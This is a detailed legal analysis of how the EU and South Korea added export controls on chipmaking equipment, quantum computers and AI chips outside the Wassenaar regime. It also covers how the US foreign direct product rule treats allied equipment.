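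Article 17(1)(a) of the EU regulation requires the Commission's changes to Annex I to conform to obligations and commitments that member states, or in some cases the EU itself, "have accepted as members of" the regimes or by ratifying a treaty. So although the Commission can update the list quickly, it has no general power to choose what goes on it.

This worked while the regimes kept agreeing on changes. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) reported that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies in Wassenaar, which also kept them off the EU list. The talks are confidential, and the paper's evidence was second-hand, mainly Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, an American export control lawyer. By September 2025, the Commission was directly blaming Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes the regimes had made in 2024.

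### Attempts to loosen the link

In September 2016 the Commission proposed a new dual-use regulation that would have split Annex I into two parts. One would have continued to follow the regimes. The other would have listed surveillance technology that the EU controlled independently, chiefly to protect human rights, and the Commission could have amended that part by delegated act without waiting for a regime to agree.

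The legislators dropped the separate list during negotiations that lasted more than four years. The regulation of May 2021 kept a catch-all for unlisted surveillance items, in Article 5, and let member states use each other's national lists. In the recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law), the legislators restated the old rule that updates to Annex I should conform to commitments accepted in the regimes. They foresaw that new technologies might call for a faster response, but they expected member states to coordinate their own measures first and then seek equivalent multilateral controls.

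The Commission returned to the problem in its White Paper of January 2024. By then the Netherlands and Spain had published national lists, and the Commission feared a patchwork of national controls. It conceded that the EU "does not have the necessary legal provisions" for uniform controls outside the regimes, except in very limited areas. The main exception was Article 5, which it described as untested, limited to surveillance technology and dependent on coordinated action by all member states. It also doubted that borrowing from national lists would produce uniform controls.

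The White Paper contained four proposals:

- to put new items on the common list
- to create a forum where governments could discuss export controls at a political level
- to coordinate new national lists better
- to bring forward an evaluation of the 2021 regulation.

In a factsheet, the European Commission (2024) says the first proposal was meant to close gaps. Helder, a lawyer at Akin, points out in *EU updates dual use export control list* that the White Paper had already named a delegated act under Article 17(1) as a possible route. The idea of using this existing power was therefore public well before the Commission tried it.

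The proposal on national lists led to a formal, non-binding recommendation in April 2025. Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency, describes it as a framework for aligning those lists with EU and multilateral standards. A common policy was harder to agree, and Bora and Rueda (2025), in a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, describe resistance from the larger member states as a major obstacle.

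### The commitments of May 2025

The legal basis for the new entries is one sentence in recital 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). On 23 May 2025, it records, member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The rest of the procedure was the usual one for an annual update:

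| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 23 May 2025 | Member states inform the Commission of their commitments |
| 5 June | The Commission sends the documents to Parliament and the Council |
| 12 June | It consults the Dual-Use Coordination Group, which includes officials from the member states |
| 8 September | It adopts the delegated regulation |
| 14 November | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 15 November | It enters into force |

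Once the 27 governments had agreed, the formal legal steps took only 25 weeks. Sixteen months had passed between the White Paper and the commitments, and the new entries took effect three years and five weeks after the American chip rules.

In the regulation, the Commission did not reproduce the commitments, say to whom the governments had made them, or say whether any Wassenaar members outside the EU had made the same ones.

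### What became a 500-series entry

Each code in Annex I shows where the entry came from. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for test and production equipment, and the 0 after it for Wassenaar. The missile regime's entries have a 1 in that place, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's a 2 and the Australia Group's a 3. The Commission gave the new items a 5. The lithography machines on the Wassenaar list are in 3B001.f, for instance, and the added ones are in 3B501.f, with a note under the old entry pointing to the new one. (South Korea uses similar numbering for its own additions.)

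The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, an unofficial guide to the changes, names 23 new entries and sub-entries with such codes. Eighteen are in the electronics category. The Dutch controls described earlier had covered many of the same things:

| EU code | Items | Earlier Dutch control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3B501.f | Lithography machines | Order of June 2023 (the most precise immersion machines) |
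| 3B501.m | Pellicles for EUV lithography | Order of June 2023 |
| 3B501.k | Dry etching machines | Order of October 2024 |
| 3B503 | Scanning electron microscopes | Order of October 2024 |
| 3E505 | Technology for gate-all-around transistors | Order of October 2024 |
| 3A501.a.16 and 4A507 | Fast processors, and computers containing them | Order of October 2024 (the processors) |
| 4A506 and 3A504 | Quantum computers and cryogenic cooling systems | Order of October 2024 |
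| 2B510 | 3D printing equipment | Order of October 2024 |

Other entries cover EUV masks, equipment for depositing thin films and growing crystalline layers, and software for extracting a chip's layout data. Some cover items for quantum computing, including silicon and germanium products and equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures. The 2025 list also added items that were not of this kind, such as peptide synthesisers, which have an ordinary Australia Group code.

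The dividing line between the Dutch and EU lithography controls is an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres, so an immersion machine with an error of 2.0 nanometres needs a licence under Dutch law but not under Annex I. The EU entry for processors should cover at least what the repealed Dutch order covered, which started at a performance score of 6,000 combined with a data-transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

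The common list did not fully replace the other national lists. Half a year after the change, the Commission's overview of May 2026 still showed French and German controls on quantum technology and chip equipment. Some of these may go further than Annex I, and others may be left over from before the change.

Japan controlled much the same items. Its cabinet order of March 2025 included cryogenic coolers, silicon and germanium materials and metal 3D printers, all of which have counterparts among the EU's 500-series entries. So do the alloy powders and programmable modules that Japan added in February 2026. The close resemblance suggests that the governments were working from shared technical texts. If those texts came from Wassenaar discussions that Russia or another member then blocked, the Commission's legal argument is much stronger.

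### What changed for exporters

The change made little difference to ASML, which already needed a Dutch licence for its most precise immersion machines and still applies to the same Dutch officials. It matters more for a dealer in Belgium who wants to sell a second-hand machine of this kind to the Chinese phone-chip factory. Before November 2025, the dealer needed a licence only if the Belgian authorities had singled out the sale, for example by relying on the Dutch list. Annex I applies in all member states and covers used goods, so the dealer now has to apply even if officials have not singled out the sale.

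National authorities still grant or refuse each licence for items on the common list, and the law does not oblige the Belgian office to judge a Chinese customer as the Dutch one would. The Netherlands no longer has to defend the listing of these items as a purely Dutch act, but the US and Chinese governments can still press it over every licence application from ASML. *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, an article from the Dutch industry body Holland High Tech, is therefore only partly right in describing the change as centralising powers so that single states need not face outside pressure alone.

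### Does a commitment made without consensus count?

The Commission reads the power in Article 17 as extending to certain commitments that member states have made as Wassenaar members, even when Wassenaar has not yet added the items to its own list. It asserts this in a single sentence of the explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), without argument, but there is a reasonable case for it.

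The wording of Article 17 helps the case for listing items without Wassenaar consensus. It refers to commitments that states have accepted, although the legislators could easily have referred to lists that the regimes have adopted or decisions taken by consensus. Article 15, on licensing decisions, refers to the commitments that member states "have each accepted", which implies that one state's commitments can differ from another's. The regimes are not legally binding, so "commitments" must include political promises. Wassenaar's founding text also leaves members free to control more than the list requires, so a promise to do so is compatible with membership.

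Adding quantum computers to the common list also fits the purpose of the power. The legislators wanted the EU to be able to respond quickly to technological developments and exporters in different member states to face the same rules. Uniform controls serve both aims better than a few national lists.

The difficulty is the phrase "as members". Wassenaar decides by consensus, so a state's commitments as a member would ordinarily be those that all the members have agreed on. A promise that 27 governments make to one another, or to the Commission, looks more like an EU agreement. If they can make it a Wassenaar commitment by calling it one, Article 17 hardly restricts what Annex I can contain, as long as all 27 agree. EU law does not favour such a generous reading, because Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators delegate only non-essential matters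 and requires them to define the scope of the power explicitly. Whether the EU should control items on its own authority, outside the regimes, is arguably an essential matter, and the legislators had fought over it between 2016 and 2021.

Some of the new regulation's wording also does not quite match its list. Annex I still opens by saying that it implements "internationally agreed dual-use controls", and recital 2 places decisions about its contents within that framework, but the separate numbering shows that some entries came from elsewhere.

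In the White Paper, the Commission conceded that it lacked the legal provisions to adopt controls independently of the regimes. Critics could quote this against the Commission too, because Article 17 had not changed in the meantime. The same document suggested using Article 17, though, so the Commission can consistently maintain that it had no power to invent controls but could adopt ones that most Wassenaar members had already worked out.

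A smaller problem is that the 27 EU states cannot all have accepted anything as Wassenaar members, because Cyprus alone is not a member. This may be why recital 3 includes the word "also". But Annex I has long applied the agreed Wassenaar list in Cyprus too, and nobody seems to have thought this exceeded the Commission's power.

On balance, the Commission's reading is defensible for items that reached an advanced stage in Wassenaar and failed because of a veto, but it would be hard to defend for an item that nobody had proposed there. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 23 entries belong to each group, because the proposals are confidential. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the additions as responses to risks on which the regimes "could not" agree unanimously, which suggests the first group, but it gives no details.

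### No objection, and no known lawsuit

Neither Parliament nor the Council objected within the two-month period. The Council's silence is unsurprising, since its members were the governments that had made the commitments. Parliament had a little more reason to object, because a broad reading of Article 17 reduces its say over the list. According to Holland High Tech, the Dutch liberal MEP Bart Groothuis welcomed the step as vital for the economic security of European companies.

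The EU courts can annul a delegated act even if neither the Parliament nor the Council objected to it. The European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026), a short account of how the Commission has used its powers under Article 17, records no court challenge. The deadline for asking the EU courts directly to annul the regulation passed in early 2026, but a company could still challenge it through a national court. If the Dutch authorities refused the company a licence for a quantum computer, or prosecutors charged it with exporting one without a licence, it could argue that the list entry was invalid, and the national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Werner and Leifer cases both reached the Court through national proceedings of this sort.

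Few exporters would have much reason to challenge a listing in court. Litigation would take years, and even if the exporter won and the item came off Annex I, the member state could put it on a national list under Article 9 within weeks. The exporter would then still need a licence.

### Why the method needs all 27

Article 17 does not explicitly require every member state to have accepted a commitment before the Commission can act on it. The Commission nevertheless relied on all of them having done so. Its position would otherwise have been weak, because Annex I binds all 27 member states, including any that had refused.

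In practice each government therefore has a veto over each 500-series item. Agreement is much easier to reach than in Wassenaar, which has 42 members including Russia, but it requires as many governments as EU sanctions do. A state with no chip industry can hold up an entry that matters only to Dutch exporters, perhaps to avoid trouble with China or to gain something in an unrelated dispute. The common list omitted the less precise immersion machines, which the Netherlands had already controlled for more than a year. Other governments may have declined to commit to controlling them, or may never have been asked to, since the machines' overlay limit of 2.40 nanometres matches an American rule and may never have been part of a Wassenaar text.

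Changing the law would have required the support of fewer governments. The EU passed the 2021 regulation under its ordinary legislative procedure, which requires Parliament's approval and a qualified majority of governments in the Council. The same procedure could give the Commission the power to list items without agreement in the multilateral regimes, even if several member states objected. But a change might have taken years, as the last revision ran from September 2016 to May 2021. The Commission instead chose a route that took months but needed every government's agreement. The EU as a whole therefore faced a real legal obstacle that Japan and the Netherlands had not faced, though its governments overcame it without changing the law once they all wanted to.

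### The second round, in 2026

The Commission used the method again the following year, adopting the next annual update on 14 September 2026. *Check your material master*, by the export control software company AEB, reports that the update appeared in the Official Journal as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 19 November and took effect the next day. Parliament and the Council had again let the objection period pass.

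The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combines 2025 decisions by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group with additional commitments that member states accepted within Wassenaar. Bollhalder (2026), in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, a guide for Swiss exporters, more bluntly describes these commitments as the EU's own controls going beyond the regimes. The two descriptions match the two readings of Article 17, but the difference does not affect whether a company needs a licence.

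The update added equipment to 3B501 for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, making and inspecting EUV masks, and cleaning wafers one at a time. It also widened the entry for integrated circuits and added semiconductor power switches. The Netherlands had added deposition equipment for both metals, along with cleaning and inspection tools, to its national list in April 2025. Individual states were starting to control items first, with the common list following a year or two later.

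The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts came up for renewal in 2026. Parliament and the Council had granted it for five years from 9 September 2021, with an automatic five-year extension unless either objected at least three months before the term ended. The Commission was due to report on the power nine months before the end of the term, in December 2025, but its report is dated 24 July 2026, about six weeks after the deadline for objecting. Parliament and the Council therefore had no formal report on the new use of the power while they could still have objected to the extension. The report lists seven delegated acts, six of them updates to the list, and concludes that there is a clear need for the extension. It mentions the additional Wassenaar commitments in one clause and does not discuss whether Article 17 covers them. The September 2026 update, adopted five days after the first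 term ended, depended on the renewal.

A clearer legal basis would require an amendment. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* opened an evaluation of the whole regulation to public comment from 23 July to 15 October 2026. The White Paper had called for the evaluation to begin in early 2025. According to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026), the Commission said changes might be needed to address emerging security threats and reduce the burden on businesses. It has not yet proposed rewriting Article 17, and until someone does, each new 500-series entry will need a new promise from all 27 governments.

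## South Korea, 2024 to 2026: amending the statute to allow controls outside the regimes

Japan, the Netherlands and the EU all controlled chipmaking equipment outside the multilateral regimes without changing the wording of the legal powers they used, but South Korea amended its law first. Its Foreign Trade Act directed the trade minister to follow the regimes when listing controlled items. In January 2024 the National Assembly amended the act so that the minister could also follow other groups of countries. South Korea is therefore the clearest case of a law hindering controls outside the regimes, although the old wording allowed the government to do more than it did.

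### What the old Article 19 said

The Public Notice on Export and Import of Strategic Items lists the items South Korea controls. Article 19 of the Act authorises the trade ministry to issue and amend this notice itself. In the 2016 text, Article 19(1) required the minister to designate items that needed a licence for reasons of international peace and national security, "in accordance with the principles of the international export control system" (Republic of Korea, 2016). Article 32 of the Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree that needs no vote in parliament, defines that system by listing the regimes in it (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, 2024).

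Exporting a designated item without a licence is a crime. Chambers gives the usual maximum penalty as five years in prison or a fine of three times the value of the goods, rising to seven years or five times the value if the exporter meant to help weapons proliferation. The ministry had reason to care about the statute's exact wording, because a company prosecuted for shipping an item that the minister had no authority to designate would have had a good defence.

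That wording left some room for interpretation because it referred to the regimes' principles, not their lists. Wassenaar's founding text lets members control items that are not on its list, so a minister could have argued that a licence requirement for immersion lithography machines followed Wassenaar's principles even though Wassenaar had never listed the machines. The cabinet could also have added a new group of chipmaking countries to the decree. But no such group existed in 2023, only a reported deal among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands with no published terms.

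Article 11 of the Act also let the minister require approval for exports of designated goods, and limit where they went, for purposes that included economic cooperation with trading partners, the development of science and technology, and trade and industrial policy. The article did not mention the regimes, but its purposes were mostly economic. A security control based on them would have resembled Japan's use of its own trade law to control CoCom items, which the Tokyo District Court found unlawful in the Nikkoten case.

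Article 5 was more relevant. It allowed restrictions needed to carry out duties under treaties and generally accepted international law to maintain international peace and security, but no treaty required anyone to control chipmaking equipment. Another ground covered harm to trade from sudden changes caused by international cooperation for peace and security. A lawyer could have based an argument on this ground, perhaps if American rules had begun to hurt Korean exporters. Another possible basis for controls was the situational licence, which the ministry was already using for cars and batteries bound for Russia.

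The Semiconductor Industry Association had told the Commerce Department in early 2022 that the Korean statute was broad enough for the minister to act without parliament. This was probably true of the Act as a whole but doubtful for Article 19, which supports the ordinary list, and every alternative to Article 19 had a weakness that an exporter's lawyer could attack. The amendment gave the ministry a secure basis for controls outside the regimes, which it could previously have imposed only with some legal risk.

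### The words added in 2024

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 25 January 2024. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change*, the minister could now designate items under the existing regimes or under "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto". The ministry attributed the change to a new trade security environment and tighter export controls internationally.

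Most of the publicity was about other parts of the amendment. The Korea Strategic Trade Institute, which tells exporters whether their goods are on the list, became the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry and gained a role in making policy. Officials could inspect classification decisions, and exporters faced new penalties for breaking licence conditions or ignoring an order to stop a shipment. The amendment took effect on 21 August 2024, six months after promulgation.

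The government also had to amend the Enforcement Decree to match the statute. Chambers dates this change to July 2024, but the decree's list of amendments shows none between December 2023 and 8 October 2024, so July may have been the date of a draft. The October version deleted nine articles from the section on strategic items. Its Article 32 is headed 국제수출통제체제 등, "international export control regimes, etc.", though the official English translation omits the "etc." The "etc." is weak evidence here, as it was in Japan's announcement of March 2025.

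### Whether South Korea can act alone

The 2024 change lets South Korea impose export controls outside the international regimes, but not unilaterally. Article 19 now refers to multilateral cooperation, so South Korea could not use it to control, on its own, a machine that no other country controlled. A presidential decree could not authorize such a control either, because under South Korea's constitution a decree can only work out matters that a statute has delegated to it. Chambers describes the change as a legal basis for "unilateral export control measures independently of international regimes", but the word "unilateral" goes too far.

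Chambers may be using "unilateral" for any control that no regime has agreed, as many lawyers do. But whether a country can act alone matters in practice. Japan can list an item that no other country controls under Article 48 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and an EU member state can do the same under Article 9 of the dual-use regulation. A South Korean minister can use Article 19 only if other countries also control the item.

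It is less clear how many other countries must take part. "Multilateral" normally means at least three countries, so an agreement between Seoul and Washington alone, like the 1987 memorandum of understanding, would probably not be enough. The cooperation must also be "equivalent" to a regime. The most sensible reading is that several countries must have agreed, for security reasons, to control the same items. Requiring as many members as Wassenaar would have made the amendment pointless, because hardly anything would qualify, while a requirement to be as formal as Wassenaar would be easy to meet, because Wassenaar is itself informal.

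It is harder to say whether countries that have only adopted similar national lists are cooperating in this sense. By late 2024 the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and several other European countries controlled many of the same chip and quantum items, each under its own law. A sceptical judge might want proof of an arrangement among them, and governments have mostly kept such arrangements confidential. But the lists overlap too closely for this to be an accident, and a court would probably be reluctant to question the ministry's judgment about its own diplomacy.

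This wording lets South Korea go ahead with whichever countries are willing, as long as there are enough of them. No single partner has a veto, whereas Russia has one in Wassenaar and each of the 27 EU governments has one over the EU's 500 series.

### The 21 items of February 2025

On 6 December 2024, the ministry published a draft of its first large addition to the strategic list since the amendment. The draft added 21 items, including quantum computers, very low temperature cooling systems and 3D printing equipment, and exporters had until 26 December to comment. The addition took effect on 28 February 2025, according to *Republic of Korea*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures.

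According to the Asia Business Daily, the ministry said that it had chosen the items based on discussions in the international regimes and that many countries had already introduced similar controls. Those discussions had not produced an agreement on quantum computers, cryogenic coolers or metal 3D printers. When the EU listed all three nine months later, it gave them 500-series codes because Wassenaar had still not reached consensus on them.

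Chambers nevertheless described the 21 items in August 2025 as covered by the regimes, and said South Korea had not yet made any designation independently of them. This looks mistaken for at least the three kinds of product that the ministry named. The statement would be true if "independently" meant that South Korea acted entirely alone, but Article 19 does not allow such designations. The ministry pointed to what many countries were already doing, which fits the new wording about equivalent cooperation much better than the old wording about the regimes.

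Three months before the draft, the United States had introduced controls in the same fields and left South Korea off the list of exempt countries, as Lee reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept. issues new export controls for quantum computing, chip making*.

The 21 items took effect 125 weeks after the American chip rules of October 2022. Japan had needed 41 weeks to control chipmaking equipment and the Netherlands 47. In South Korea's case:

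- 68 weeks passed before the National Assembly voted
- the amendment took another 30 weeks to come into force
- the ministry published its draft 15 weeks after that
- the items were in force 12 weeks later.

Changing the law clearly added to the delay, by the 30 weeks and by however long the bill spent in the ministry and in parliament. But a government in a hurry could have prepared its list during the 30 weeks and published it on the first day the law allowed, and South Korea did not.

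The South Korean government may have had a commercial reason to delay. In February 2025 the newly renamed trade security agency published reports on the latest Dutch and Japanese controls. According to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*, the reports concluded that the controls would have a limited effect on South Korea's chip industry and might even create opportunities for it. Governments considering export controls usually worry about losing sales to foreign competitors, and for a while some of those competitors were South Korean. The reports show that one of the government's agencies had noticed this advantage, but they do not prove that the government delayed because of it.

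### Korean entries for chips and equipment

By July 2026 the strategic list contained two groups of entries that did not come from any regime. Entries 3A901 to 3A903 covered integrated circuits, including chips for artificial intelligence in 3A903, and entries 3B901 to 3B904 covered chipmaking equipment. South Korea uses EU-style codes, in which the digit 9 is not assigned to any regime.

The ministry probably added most of these entries with the 21 items of February 2025. The American rule of September 2024 had used 900-series codes for its new entries, including 3A901, 3B903 and 3B904, and South Korea seems to have borrowed the style. The thresholds in the AI chip entry also matched those the Netherlands had adopted in October 2024, two months before the Korean draft. But press reports of the ministry's announcement mentioned quantum computers, cooling and printing but no AI chips, so some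 of the entries may date from later in 2025 or from early 2026. In either case, the old wording of Article 19 would have been a doubtful legal basis for them.

These entries name no country. Under Article 19, an exporter needs a licence to send a designated item from South Korea to any foreign country. The requirement also covers transfers of designated technology from a South Korean national to a foreigner in cases the decree specifies. As in Japan and the Netherlands, the government can treat China differently when it decides on licence applications.

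South Korea is in an unusual position because its own chipmakers run large factories in China. When one of them sends a listed machine from a plant in South Korea to its plant in China, it is the exporter and has to apply for a license. The South Korean licensing officer may then be deciding whether a South Korean company can keep its own factory up to date, whereas a Dutch officer reviewing a Chinese order usually weighs a Dutch seller's interests against a security risk.

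### The proposal of July 2026

On 28 April 2026 the ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with companies, covering chips, AI and quantum technology. ETNews reported that officials wanted companies to help prepare international negotiations and changes to the system (*美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화*, 2026). On 13 July the ministry proposed rewriting the chip and equipment entries.

BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a client note from a Seoul law firm, explains the proposal. The 900-series entries would become 500-series entries, with several additions:

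| Proposed code | Items | Earlier allied controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A501.a.16 | Fast processors | Netherlands 2024, EU 2025 |
| 4A507 | Computers and assemblies containing those processors | EU 2025 |
| 3B501.a.1 | Equipment for growing crystalline layers of silicon or silicon germanium | Netherlands 2023 |
| 3B501.f | Lithography machines that the existing entry misses | Japan and Netherlands 2023, EU 2025 |
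| 3B501.m | Pellicles for EUV lithography | Japan and Netherlands 2023, EU 2025 |
| 3B501.n | Eight kinds of deposition equipment | Some in the Netherlands 2023 and 2025 |

Four of these codes (3A501.a.16, 4A507, 3B501.f and 3B501.m) also appear in the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. South Korea had first numbered its additions in the American style and was now switching to the European one. The renumbering does not change which items need a licence, but it makes the lists easier to use for a company that exports from both South Korea and the EU. It is also further evidence that the governments were working from shared texts.

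The deposition entry is the longest addition. It covers equipment for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and for depositing cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium. One item covers equipment that fills gaps narrower than 25 nanometres with insulating material without leaving holes. The Netherlands had controlled this kind of equipment since September 2023, nearly three years earlier.

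The new lithography entry addresses the gap that left the immersion machine off the Wassenaar list. No South Korean company makes immersion machines, but the country's chipmakers own many of them. Suppose the Chinese phone-chip factory could not get a Dutch licence for a new machine and looked for a used one in South Korea. The seller would not need a licence under the existing entry, but could need one under the new entry. If South Korea has copied the EU's wording along with its code, the new licence requirement would apply only to the most precise machines, those with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less.

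BKL says the purpose of the list changes is to align with the regimes and "comparable multilateral cooperation", nearly the phrase the National Assembly added to Article 19. The same package contained ordinary regime items, such as peptide synthesisers and equipment for separating hydrogen isotopes. Like the Commission, the ministry used one annual procedure for both the items the regimes had agreed and those they had not.

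The package also moved exporters' promises from an application form into the notice. An exporter must check the identity of the buyer, the recipient and the end user before applying. If it later has doubts about any of them, even after the sale, it must stop exporting to that party and consult the licensing authority. BKL expects little change in daily practice because exporters were already signing the same promises.

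The proposal did much less about unlisted items going to China. It revised a classification form on which exporters of catch-all goods choose the destination from five countries: Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. China is not one of them. An exporter selling ordinary components to a Chinese chip factory would therefore rarely need to consider the catch-all, and the reach of South Korea's controls on China depends almost entirely on which items are listed.

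The ministry took comments until 12 August and planned for the changes to take effect on 1 September 2026. It is unclear whether they took effect then, so the discussion below treats the new chip test as a proposal.

### One chip under the old and new tests

Entry 3A903 required a licence for a chip with both a total processing performance of at least 6,000 and a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The proposed entry keeps the performance threshold but drops the data-transfer condition.

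Malaysia's trade ministry, which shares its initials with Japan's old one, gives the formula for total processing performance in a directive on AI chips (MITI, 2025):

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The result is the same as multiplying operations per second by bit length, as in the American rule of 2022.

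A chip that performs 500 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000, which is above 6,000. If it exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, its connections are too slow to meet the second condition. The old Korean entry would therefore let it go to China without a licence, but the proposed entry would require one.

The first American rule also had a data-transfer condition, and Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market to stay below its threshold, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the condition with a test of performance density, which is the chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Since then, a data-centre chip has come under the strictest American category if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with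 a performance density of at least 5.92.

Two more invented chips, both for data centres, show how far the Korean test still differs:

| Chip | Score | Data transfer (GB/s) | Old Korean test | Proposed Korean test | US, October 2022 | US, October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chip above | 8,000 | 400 | Free | Controlled | Free | Controlled |
| Slower, with fast connections | 5,120 | 900 | Free | Free | Controlled | Controlled |
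| Small, 500 mm² | 3,200 | 400 | Free | Free | Free | Controlled |

The second chip falls between the two countries' thresholds, since the American figure of 4,800 is a fifth lower than the Korean one. The third has a density of 3,200 ÷ 500 = 6.4, which is above the American limit, and the Korean entry has no density test. A buyer could get round the Korean threshold by ordering more of these smaller chips and linking them together. The density test makes that harder under American rules. (The United States also controls some weaker chips in a second category.)

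Japan dropped the data-transfer condition in February 2026 and kept its threshold at 6,000, so South Korea was following Japan more than it was following the United States on this point. BKL advises makers of AI accelerators, graphics processors and programmable chips to reclassify their products. The change matters less to South Korea's largest chip companies because they mainly export memory chips, which do no processing and so have no score.

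By then, some companies were more concerned about customers who never receive a chip. 김 (2026) reports in *"해외서 AI 접속만 해도 수출통제?"…국내 기업 대응 고심* that in November 2026 a researcher from the trade security agency told AI and software firms that officials had already classified some cloud services and online software as strategic items.

### Why the law on Korean know-how was no substitute

South Korea could already restrict exports of chip technology without reference to any regime, under its industrial technology protection law. The law, first passed in 2006, lets the trade minister designate "national core technologies". To qualify, a technology must have high value in domestic and foreign markets or strong growth potential, and its leak abroad must threaten serious harm to South Korea's security and economy (Shin & Kim, 2025, *첨단기술, 국가핵심기술 및 전략기술 관련 제도의 비교*, a law firm's comparison of Korean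 technology lists).

Owners of a core technology may need government approval to export it, and foreign takeovers of companies that hold one can also require approval. Under amendments in force since 22 July 2025, the minister can also tell a company to apply for a ruling on whether it holds a core technology, as the same firm explains in *개정 산업기술보호법 시행령의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2025).

But the protection law covers know-how, while the allied chip controls mostly cover goods. A South Korean company can sell a deposition machine to a Chinese factory and keep the designs at home, so the law does little to restrict such a sale. If anything, it is meant to encourage these sales, because a country that keeps its manufacturing secrets can go on exporting what it makes with them. The law also would not help control the sale of a used Dutch lithography machine, since the know-how in that machine is not South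 Korean.

The two kinds of law also address different harms. The protection law is concerned with what South Korea would lose if the technology leaked, while an export control is concerned with what the buyer could do with the item. A process for making better television screens might be worth billions to South Korean companies but have no military use. An older etching machine might be useful to a military supplier even though its design is no longer much of a secret. A minister would have trouble showing that the etching technology met the protection law's test for a core technology, and designating it would still not control the machine itself.

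The two laws overlap when a South Korean chipmaker wants to bring a new production process to its factory in China. The protection law can stop or delay that transfer, which may slow China's chip industry as effectively as an export control. The government had this power long before 2024 and could use it without any regime's agreement. South Korea's legislators had thus been willing to let a minister restrict technology exports alone to protect the country's own industry. They had tied the minister to the regimes only in the law on strategic goods, where restrictions mainly meant lost sales for South Korean companies.

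## The US equivalence test of 2024 and what allied laws still could not match

On 2 December 2024, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required US licenses for South Korean chipmaking equipment bound for China but exempted Japanese and Dutch equipment. Japan and the Netherlands apparently qualified for the exemption because they had added chipmaking machines to their control lists in 2023. South Korea published its draft list of 21 items four days after the rule. But the United States was also using tools other than lists against China's chip industry, and allied laws had few counterparts to them.

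### How American law reaches a machine built abroad

Export controls normally apply to goods leaving a country's own territory. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also requires licences for some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology and ship to other countries. The Commerce Department has written several versions of the rule, each covering particular products and particular destinations, buyers or uses. The October 2022 measures included one for advanced chips and another for supercomputers.

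The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two more foreign direct product rules, both for chipmaking equipment. The agency said Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology. One rule covers specified advanced machines going to China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only if the deal involves a company with a special mark on the Entity List, the American list of restricted foreign buyers.

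Suppose a South Korean company builds a machine for depositing thin films and sells it to a Chinese chip factory. To find out whether it needs an American licence, it has to work through four questions:

1. Is the machine of a kind that the rule specifies?
2. Is it going to China?
3. Did American technology or software, or factory equipment derived from them, go into making the machine or any chip inside it?
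4. Does an exemption apply?

The answer to the third question is almost always yes. Modern machines contain chips, and the agency presumes that every chip comes from a factory with at least one relevant American tool. An exporter who disagrees has to resolve the matter before shipping. Allen and Goldston conclude that effectively all the world's chips count as American for this purpose. Foreign products with only a little American content are usually exempt from US jurisdiction, but the agency allows no such exemption for these machines if they contain a US-origin chip.

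The same rule restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to AI processors. A stack needs a licence for China if it exceeds 2 on this measure:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes transferred per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A memory stack that transfers 400 gigabytes a second and measures 100 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of 4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, twice the limit. Every stack in production at the time exceeded the limit. The existing version of the rule for advanced chips covered memory made abroad, which mattered most to South Korea, the world's largest supplier of memory chips.

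Allen and Goldston suggest that South Korea could gain an exemption for both its machines and its memory by adopting equivalent controls, but the rule offers that exemption only for machines. The main relief for memory is a licence exception for less powerful stacks, with a density below 3.3, that American or allied companies send to packaging plants. The companies must account for the stacks they send and get back.

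### Why Japan and the Netherlands were exempt and South Korea was not

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted exporters in 33 named countries. These include Japan, Britain and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, but not South Korea. In explaining the version for marked companies, the bureau wrote that the governments of the exempt countries belonged to multilateral regimes and had the authority to control the most important machines.

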